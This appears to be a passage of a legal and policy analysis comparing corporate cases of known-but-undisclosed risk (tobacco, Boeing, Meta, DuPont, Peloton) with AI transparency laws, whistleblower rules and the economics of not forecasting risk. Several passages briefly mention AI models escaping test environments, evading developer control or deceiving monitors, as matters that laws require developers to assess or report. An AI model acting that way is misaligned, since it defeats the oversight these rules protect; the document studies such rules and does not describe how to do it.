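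Kessler also found that the companies had used their research to design cigarettes that delivered enough nicotine to keep smokers addicted. A company that relies on a finding to design its product will struggle to persuade a judge that it considered the finding unproven. The US Surgeon General came to agree with the companies' own researchers, concluding in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer and in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. These conclusions made later denials harder to explain as honest disagreement.

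The appeals court upheld liability for every defendant except two industry bodies, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, and sent four parts of Kessler's order back to her (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*). The companies asked the Supreme Court to review the case, including whether Altria, Philip Morris's parent, had intended to defraud anyone (Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*). The Court declined in 2010.

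The government won much less than it wanted. It had sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but the appeals court ruled in 2005 that the statute didn't allow this. The main remedy was an order to publish corrective statements about smoking. The first appeared in newspapers and on television in late 2017, 18 years after the government sued.

### Boeing's safety review

The case against Boeing took less time and required less proof. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down. In November, Boeing's internal Safety Review Board decided that this repeated activation was an "airplane safety issue" the company had to fix, because pilots might not have enough time to regain control. Engineers concluded that Boeing should redesign the software but that the planes could keep flying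 in the meantime. By mid-November, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew of the board's conclusions.

Boeing was then preparing a press release. Some drafts mentioned the software update, according to Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog citing the SEC's later order. Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was spending too much time "playing defense", and suggested removing the discussion of the redesign. The final version, issued on November 27, did not mention MCAS and assured passengers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's share price rose by 4.8%.

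A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. In April, Muilenburg told analysts that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through the plane's certification. He had already seen a message in which a Boeing employee wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about MCAS.

The SEC charged Boeing and Muilenburg under Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which apply when someone offers or sells securities. Boeing had sold bonds in 2019 without correcting its statements. The SEC needs to prove only negligence under these provisions, so it didn't have to show that Muilenburg set out to deceive anyone. Private investors generally can't sue under the two provisions.

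In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2022), so no court tested the SEC's case. Boeing could have argued that it honestly believed the plane was safe to fly, since its engineers and, at the time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. But a passenger who read the assurance would have been unlikely to guess that Boeing's safety board had just identified a fault that could make the plane unrecoverable.

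In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The SEC didn't need this forecast. It came from the FAA a few days after the press release, so it could not have shown what Boeing knew in November.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had studied its young users in detail. Staff had known since 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like". According to an internal document from June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who approach children for sexual purposes. In August 2022, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use over a week.

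New Mexico sued Meta in 2023. At trial, the state argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with this research, much of which the company had kept secret, according to MLex. Meta regularly published reports on the "prevalence" of material that broke its rules. But Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that these reports measured how well the company detected problems, not how often teenagers encountered them. The two measures could differ widely. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who also testified, had told the US Senate in 2023 that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in an internal survey reported unwanted sexual advances within the past week.

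The state's first claim was under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which covers false or misleading statements that a company makes knowingly and penalizes willful violations. Internal research therefore mattered more than it would under California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't require knowledge.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience. Meta said it would appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury estimated that 75,000 people under 18 in the state would not have used Meta's platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, Meta owed $375 million. For comparison, Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state.

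A second trial, without a jury, concerned public nuisance. Meta's experts testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence. In August, he held that Meta had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He also found that its published reports did not adequately disclose the risks or correct its misrepresentations. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment.

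### When knowledge alone creates a duty to report

The suits against Exxon, the tobacco companies, Boeing and Meta all relied at least partly on what the companies had told the public. But a chemical company can break the law by saying nothing. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The only exception is when the company knows the EPA has already been adequately informed.

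Under EPA guidance, companies should not wait for conclusive evidence before reporting a risk, and they normally have 30 days to report it. The agency considers both how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, evidence that a chemical can cause them may be enough to require a report, even if few people have been exposed to it. The duty to report also covers chemicals that a company uses only for research.

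One well-known case involved PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon at a West Virginia plant. According to the EPA, DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The company later found the chemical in local drinking water at levels above its own safety guideline. The EPA learned of this only in 2001, from a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of people living near the plant.

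DuPont denied that it had been obliged to report the data. It had some grounds for this position on the 1981 finding, because a chemical can cross the placenta without doing harm. But a study had already linked PFOA to birth defects in rats, and together the two results gave the EPA good reason to want to know. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The penalty was the largest administrative one the EPA had ever obtained, but it was small compared with the roughly $671 million that DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid in 2017 to settle some 3,550 personal injury claims over PFOA.

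Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act also applies to information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product violates a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report such information to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting it. A company that isn't sure whether it must report can investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days.

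Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, began receiving reports in December 2018 that one of its treadmills was pulling people and objects underneath it. By the time it reported the problem to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in March 2021, it had received more than 150 such reports, and a child had died. In 2023, Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million. It could not have excused the delay by saying it was still estimating the likelihood of another accident.

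These laws don't guarantee that the public finds out. The EPA publishes many of the reports it receives, with confidential business information removed. But the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally can't release a company's report unless the company agrees, the two sides settle on a remedy such as a recall, the commission starts a case, or it finds that public health requires disclosure. This confidentiality makes companies more willing to report early, but customers may keep using a dangerous product while officials decide what to do.

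### Why some cases succeeded

How directly the private document contradicted the public statement mattered more to the outcome than the legal standard did. The federal government won its case against the tobacco companies even though it had to prove intent to defraud, and New York lost to Exxon under a standard that didn't require proof of intent.

The tobacco companies denied what their scientists had concluded, that smoking causes cancer and nicotine is addictive. Exxon's two carbon costs measured different things, but a difference of this kind doesn't always protect a company. Meta's published figures also measured something different from its internal research, and this counted against the company. The audience's understanding of the published figure matters most. A parent who reads that harmful material is rare will probably conclude that children seldom encounter it, whereas Ostrager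 saw no evidence that investors had confused Exxon's two costs.

Specific assurances were easier to challenge than general ones, but context could make a broad statement specific enough. "As safe as any airplane" might be puffery in an advertisement, but Boeing published it a month after a fatal crash, when passengers and investors wanted to know whether that model had a fault.

Companies also fared worse when they had reached a conclusion internally. Boeing's safety board made a formal decision that its engineers acted on, and DuPont had laboratory results. New York's case, by contrast, relied on assumptions about costs decades away, which planners could reasonably set in several ways. Exxon's warming projections fall in between, because they were forecasts but agreed closely with independent science. The Massachusetts case may show whether that agreement is enough to make Exxon liable.

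However, a few famous cases can't establish a rule. Boeing and DuPont settled, an appeals court could overturn the verdict against Meta, and companies with the most damaging documents often settle before anyone outside sees those documents.

### Are AI forecasts as strong as this evidence?

AI developers' test results can be as strong as the evidence against Boeing. A case would closely resemble Boeing's if a developer's security team formally decided that a model could escape its test environment, and the company told the public the next week that its testing was safe. The resemblance would be even closer if an executive had removed the finding from a draft.

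Forecasts about future AI models are usually weaker than Exxon's climate projections. Exxon's scientists could rely on well-understood physics, and independent groups using similar methods got nearly the same answer. AI forecasters have no comparable theory of when a model will gain a given ability, and they disagree widely. Supran and colleagues could also check Exxon's projections against decades of temperature readings, while a forecast about one model's abilities can be checked against only one result.

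A developer's track record could partly make up for this. Suppose its forecasters had given each of 50 earlier events a 40% chance, and about 20 had happened. Executives would then have good reason to trust the next 40% forecast, and a plaintiff could argue that they did trust it. Without such a record, executives could more plausibly say they regarded the number as a guess.

In one respect, AI forecasts are better evidence than the carbon costs in the New York case. Ostrager thought investors would not care about costs 20 or 30 years away. An AI developer may be predicting what its next model will do within months, and that model may account for much of the company's value. Developers also publish definitions of their capability thresholds. If their forecasters use the same definitions, the company can't easily claim that its private and public statements were about different things.

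A state may also struggle to get a court to prevent a future harm. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court limited its nuisance remedy to harms that were already happening or "highly probable", following earlier rulings that a merely uncertain danger doesn't justify an order. Meta's harms were already happening, but a 40% forecast about an unreleased model would probably not meet that standard. Evidence that current models had repeatedly escaped from testing might meet it.

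Lab A's case partly resembles both Boeing's and Exxon's. Its promise that safeguards will come first is specific, and the forecast concerns nearly the same question. But the forecast is only an estimate, and 40% doesn't amount to a conclusion that the promise is false. Lab A's case would be much more like Boeing's if its managers had reviewed the forecast, formally recorded that the safeguards were likely to be late, and left the promise on the website.

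Neither reporting statute would help an outsider obtain the forecast. An AI model isn't a chemical, and Lab A sells to businesses, so its model is probably not a consumer product even if software can be one. If Lab A were a chemical company with early test results pointing to a comparable danger, it would probably have to report them to the EPA within 30 days, regardless of what it had told the public on its website.

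## Which AI laws require risk assessments to be handed over?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to send the state summaries of some of their risk assessments. Only California's is in force so far. None of the three directly requires a developer to make a forecast. The European Union's code of practice calls for one, but only from companies that chose to sign it.

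A company can lawfully avoid disclosing risk forecasts by making none, if the law only requires it to report those it has, or by keeping them private, if the law only prohibits misstating them.

### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

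The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
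- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious dangers. If criminals closely direct a model as it attacks a power grid, the harm may not count, because humans were overseeing it. Separate incidents can't be added together either. If a model crippled 100 hospitals in unconnected attacks that cost $50 million each, the damage would total $5 billion, but no single attack would reach the $1 billion threshold. But the act sets no minimum probability. A developer couldn't ignore a 2% risk of disaster just because it was unlikely, though it might argue that so small a risk isn't "material".

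SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk and manages the models it uses internally. The developer must then follow its framework, so the act can indirectly require forecasts. If a company commits in its framework to estimating every six months when its models will reach the next threshold, skipping an estimate would break the law. But the company chooses whether to make that commitment, and it can withdraw it as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, so the forecasts called for in its Responsible Scaling Policy aren't necessarily enforceable under the act.

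Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. The summaries probably don't have to include forecasts that staff made outside the framework.

### Reporting an assessment that already exists

SB 53 has a different rule for models that a developer uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use. The word "any" seems broad enough to include forecasts as well as completed tests.

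The duty still doesn't cover a forecast that criminals will misuse a model after its release, because that isn't about internal use. It may not cover a forecast about a planned model either, because the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the required computing power. The state could argue that the act covers developers as soon as they begin training, so the legislature can't have meant them to ignore risks until training ends. That argument is reasonable for a half-trained model but weaker for one that is only planned.

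The summary doesn't have to include a probability. Charnock and colleagues note that the act doesn't specify what developers should disclose about internal use, and they propose a list that includes how long models work without human direction, how much of the training process human experts review, and whether staff have tested if a model can fool its monitors. This information would help a regulator, but it would mostly describe current models and practices, and it wouldn't include what the developer expects its next model to be able to do.

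Late amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The enacted law exempts the summaries from public records requests, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model got past its monitors, but a weaker reason to withhold a bare estimate that safeguards will be late, which would be of little use to an attacker.

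Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most of these involve harm that has already happened. But even if no harm has occurred, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". To decide whether to report, the developer has to judge how much the episode changes the risk, which is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring an updated forecast.

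### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone bought anything, relied on the statement or lost money. The ban covers only statements, so a developer doesn't violate it by saying nothing.

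The act makes an exception for a statement "made in good faith" that was also reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief is not enough. If an executive sincerely assures the public that safeguards will be ready but never asks the company's own forecasters, a court could still find the assurance unreasonable. A company that had read a pessimistic forecast could still rely on the exception if it had good grounds to reject the forecast, such as better results from later tests.

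Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the late amendments. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban without facing a penalty under SB 53. The state might still be able to sue it under the Unfair Competition Law.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that violations may be hard to detect. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems largely right, because SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections or audits. California's investigation of OpenAI shows that the state can demand documents, but that investigation began after a widely reported attack.

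### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its ban on misleading statements. Connecticut copied only the parts about employees. The table compares what each law and the EU's code require developers to share about risks the public may not know about.

| Law | What the developer shares | With whom | How often | Is it confidential? |
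|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Yes, but other agencies may receive them |
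| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The state's emergency management agency | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2028 | An independent auditor's report | The public, the agency and the attorney general | Every year | Partly; the developer can redact it |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employees' reports of catastrophic danger | The company's own officers and directors | At least every quarter | It stays inside the company |
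| EU code of practice | A safety framework with estimated dates for higher risk levels | The European Commission's AI Office | When the company adopts or updates it | Mostly; the public may get a summary |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers have already amended it to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two laws still differ in some ways. Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state office can pass the summaries to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the act. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass on incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries.

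New York's office can also make rules requiring more reporting if they would improve safety and transparency. It might be able to require developers to submit forecasts without a new law, although a developer would probably dispute that. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The New York bill appears to contain a copying error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably still protect the summaries, because the bill elsewhere requires the office to let developers submit them confidentially.

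Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess whether the developer has complied with a section that includes the ban on misleading statements. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials without redactions. It could therefore ask for the company's forecasts and compare them with its public assurances, though a less thorough auditor might only check that the company had published the right documents. The developer pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

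The Connecticut General Assembly's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), doesn't require developers to give the state their risk assessments. By January 1, 2027, large developers must set up a process for employees who work on catastrophic risk to report dangers anonymously. At least quarterly, the company must share each report, and updates on its response, with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses of wrongdoing.

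The act requires companies to share the employees' reports themselves, although Pao and colleagues describe this as a duty to prepare quarterly reports summarizing the employees' concerns. Sharing the originals is better for an employee with a pessimistic forecast, because a manager can't soften it in a summary. The maximum penalty is only $1,000 per violation. California and Illinois require a similar internal process.

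### Europe's request for forecasts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must assess and reduce the risk, but the act gives little detail on how, so the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Providers can use the code's Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with the act (European Commission, 2025).

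Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), each signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The signatory must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. It must also justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

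For example, a developer could estimate a 50% chance of reaching the next tier by June and an 80% chance by December. It could also comply by writing "between June and December", which would give officials much less information. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based largely on the code, with a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers".

The code requires signatories to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, but the dates it requests are for capabilities. Officials could therefore learn when a dangerous ability is likely to arrive without learning the chance that the safeguards will be late. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but they can do so in words instead of numbers.

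A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its full framework within five business days of adopting or updating it. It also submits a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

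By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the act, and has to show that it does so in some other way.

The Commission enforces the act, not the code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests for information.

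A signatory that left out its timeline estimates wouldn't automatically be breaking the act. But it would lose an easy way to show that it had complied, and the Commission could ask for the estimates directly.

### How a confidential report can become evidence

Suppose a developer tells New York in a March summary that its safeguards may not be ready for its next model, and in April its chief executive tells investors that safety work is ahead of schedule. The summary would be evidence against the company, and harder to dismiss than one researcher's guess.

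An exemption from public records laws stops a journalist from getting the summary from the state, but a state attorney general may still be able to subpoena the company's copy. Under federal law, investors who sue the company usually can't demand documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. They need evidence of what executives knew to get that far, but the summary that would provide this evidence is confidential.

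Pao and colleagues expect this kind of comparison to lead to more lawsuits like the one over Cruise's driverless cars. They cite Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, which counted 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. In one of their examples, a company's official report describes an incident-reporting system for a single family of models, but its chief executive tells investors that the system covers everything customers build with those models. They advise companies to check their public statements for words such as "all" and "fully", and to use one process to review everything they say about AI.

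A summary for California covers the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from internal use, while a remark to investors may be about ordinary product safety. If the two differ, a developer could argue that they describe different things and so don't contradict each other, as Exxon did over its two carbon costs.

The internal reporting processes in California, Illinois and Connecticut may matter more to investors than the summaries do. Investors have often failed to show that a damaging document reached the executives who made the public statements. Once an employee's report reaches the officers and directors, they can't easily deny knowing about it.

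### Employees who reveal a forecast

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer's risk forecasters would usually qualify. The company can't retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them if they reasonably believe that it has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

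This partly addresses a complaint former employees made in 2024, that whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct but not dangers that are legal. However, SB 53 protects employees only when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, so it doesn't protect someone who gives a forecast to a newspaper. The late amendments also removed contractors from its protections.

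A forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet may not show that the company's activities pose a danger now. An employee would often be safer reporting that a public statement was misleading, because such a statement violates the act. They need only reasonable cause to believe this, so they would be protected even if a court later found the statement lawful. If an employee proves that reporting a problem contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

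Illinois has similar protections, and it amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that it covers disclosures to the press. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labor law protects some disclosures.

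Federal securities law offers another route, because SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

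In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Such agreements could break the SEC's Rule 21F-17 even if OpenAI never enforced them. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

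Rule 21F-17 helps a forecaster only if the forecast points to a possible securities violation, for example because it contradicts what the company told investors. The forecaster may also worry about revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

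Congress has considered closing this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody had broken a law. They could report it to federal officials, Congress or a supervisor, and companies could not make them waive these rights. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

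### What Lab A would have to report

Suppose that Lab A is a large frontier developer and its next model is partly trained. Staff already use early versions to write code.

Lab A would probably have to include its 40% forecast in its next summary for California, since the model could attack other networks while staff are using it. Lab A's best counterargument is that it forecast an ability, not a catastrophe. If there were a 1% chance that a model with this ability would do more than $1 billion of damage, the overall risk would be 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.4%. Lab A might say that it never made the second estimate, or that 0.4% isn't material. Neither answer is very convincing if Lab A uses the forecast to decide how tightly to secure the model, because that treats the forecast as an assessment of serious risk.

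Lab A's website promises that safeguards will come first. This is a statement about how the lab manages catastrophic risk, and California could argue that it is misleading, given the 40% forecast. An executive who had never read the forecast might have approved the promise in good faith, but would have to explain why it was reasonable not to ask about it. The exception would probably protect Lab A if the forecast were 5%. It almost certainly wouldn't if the forecast were 90%, unless later evidence had given Lab A good reason to reject it.

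From January, New York's law will raise the same questions, and also whether leaving an old promise on a website counts as making a statement. Lab A would have more reason to correct the page, because the office that receives its summary could send the summary to the attorney general. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could ask to see the forecast. In Connecticut, Lab A would have no duty to share the forecast with anyone unless an employee reported the danger through the internal process. Its officers and directors would then have to receive that report within about three months.

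If Lab A had signed the EU code, it would have to estimate when its models would reach the tier that includes breaking into networks unaided. It's unclear whether it would have to reveal the 40% figure, because that figure also depends on when the safeguards will be ready. If it hadn't signed, the Commission could still demand the forecast and fine Lab A for a misleading answer.

The hospital would probably learn nothing from these reports. A forecaster could take the 40% estimate to California's attorney general, but SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she gave it to the hospital.

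## Does legal exposure change which forecasts developers make?

An AI developer has a reason to avoid forecasting if courts will hold it liable only for dangers it actually knew about. Studies of other industries suggest that companies respond to this incentive, often by writing less down or showing documents to fewer people. There is little direct evidence that any AI developer has given up a forecast for legal reasons. Some developers have made their public commitments vaguer, but competition and the difficulty of forecasting could also explain that.

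### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose a forecast costs a developer $1 million. It has a 20% chance of revealing a safety shortfall, which would cost $30 million to fix. An unfixed shortfall has a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm.

A developer that forecasts and fixes any shortfall it finds pays 1 + 0.2 × 30 = $7 million on average. If it doesn't forecast, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = $10 million. Forecasting therefore saves society $3 million on average, but most of the harm may fall on other people. The developer will compare the $7 million with the part of the $10 million it expects to pay.

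If the developer is liable only for shortfalls it actually knew about, it won't forecast, because it pays nothing if it stays ignorant. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm whether or not it knew about the shortfall, so forecasting costs less than the $10 million it would pay by staying ignorant.

Many courts also hold companies responsible for dangers they should have known about. If q is the probability that a court will find the danger knowable, ignorance has an expected cost of $10 million × q. The developer forecasts only if this exceeds $7 million, which requires q to be above 0.7. If q is 0.6, the expected cost is $6 million and the developer does not forecast, even though society would be better off if it did.

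In a more general analysis, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about a risk, because they bear all the harm they cause.

That conclusion assumes the developer can pay the damages. If the developer in the example could pay no more than $50 million, ignorance would cost it only 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = $5 million under strict liability, and it wouldn't forecast. It wouldn't even fix a shortfall it already knew about, because the fix costs $30 million and the expected damages would be $25 million. An AI catastrophe could easily cause more harm than any developer could pay for, so strict liability may not be enough to make forecasting worthwhile.

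### How a duty to disclose can discourage forecasts

A company may also avoid studying a risk because it would have to publish the result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, they publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers become suspicious of companies that publish nothing, but they can't tell whether a company is hiding a bad result or never studied the risk.

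For example, suppose a forecast costs a developer $3 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Publishing good news would raise the developer's profits by $10 million, and publishing bad news would lower them by $10 million. A developer that must publish either result expects to gain nothing from the forecast, so it won't pay for one. If it can hide bad news, the forecast is worth 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, which is more than it costs, so the developer will pay for it.

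Customers' suspicion of companies that publish nothing strengthens this effect. If publishing nothing costs a company $2 million in lost sales, good news is worth $12 million more than silence, and the forecast is worth $6 million.

In the full model, a forecast is worth something to a company even when disclosure is mandatory, because the company can adjust its prices to the result. But it is always worth more when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule could be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals companies' bad news, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to do more research and publish more good news. They could not find a simple way to tell which effect would be larger.

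The model concerns customers who want to know whether a product will hurt them, so it could apply to a business worried that an AI agent will delete its records. It fits less well when the likely victims are strangers, such as a hospital that criminals attack using AI. Customers may hardly react to forecasts of that kind of harm. The developer would then gain little from publishing a good forecast, and the freedom to hide a bad one would do little to encourage research.

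The model also assumes that the government can at least sometimes find out whether a company has the information. That is plausible for laboratory results, which leave records, but less so for a forecast, which a researcher can tell an executive without writing it down.

### Chemicals that nobody tested

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner found a similar problem with toxic chemicals. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and blamed this partly on liability law.

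To win a lawsuit, someone who gets cancer decades after exposure to a chemical usually needs research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but the results could help people sue it, and even an exemplary testing program wouldn't reliably protect it from liability. If it does no research, the victims may never have enough evidence. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) argues that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling what scientists know about their products.

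The 80% figure doesn't show how much of the ignorance was due to liability. Testing is expensive, and competitors can often use the results for free. Wagner also blamed government programs that failed to make companies test. The figure is nearly thirty years old, and Congress strengthened the main federal law on chemicals in 2016.

Ignorance may protect AI developers less than it protected chemical makers. Wagner acknowledged that her argument may not hold for harms that appear soon after exposure, because their cause is easier to prove. A cyberattack often leaves logs that investigators can examine within days, so its victims may not need the developer's research. Chemicals are a closer comparison for slow harms with many possible causes, such as a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health.

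Wagner also distinguished questions that companies could answer with reasonable research from questions that science cannot answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, researchers would need to expose three million animals and compare them with three million others, an experiment that nobody runs.

AI developers can answer some questions about risk by experiment, but not others. They can test whether a model can escape from a particular test environment, and a company that skips this test may well be avoiding the result deliberately. But no experiment can establish the probability that AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe within ten years, so a company that doesn't estimate it may simply not know how.

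### Do jurors punish companies for studying risks?

The first example assumed that fixing a shortfall removes all the danger. Suppose instead that the fix leaves a 10% chance of the $100 million harm, and that a jury would add $300 million in punitive damages if it saw the forecast. Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Forecasting would then cost the developer 7 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 400 = $15 million. Not forecasting never costs the developer more than $10 million, so it wouldn't forecast, however likely courts were to find the danger knowable. Forecasting would still be better for society, because it would cost $7 million and leave $2 million of expected harm.

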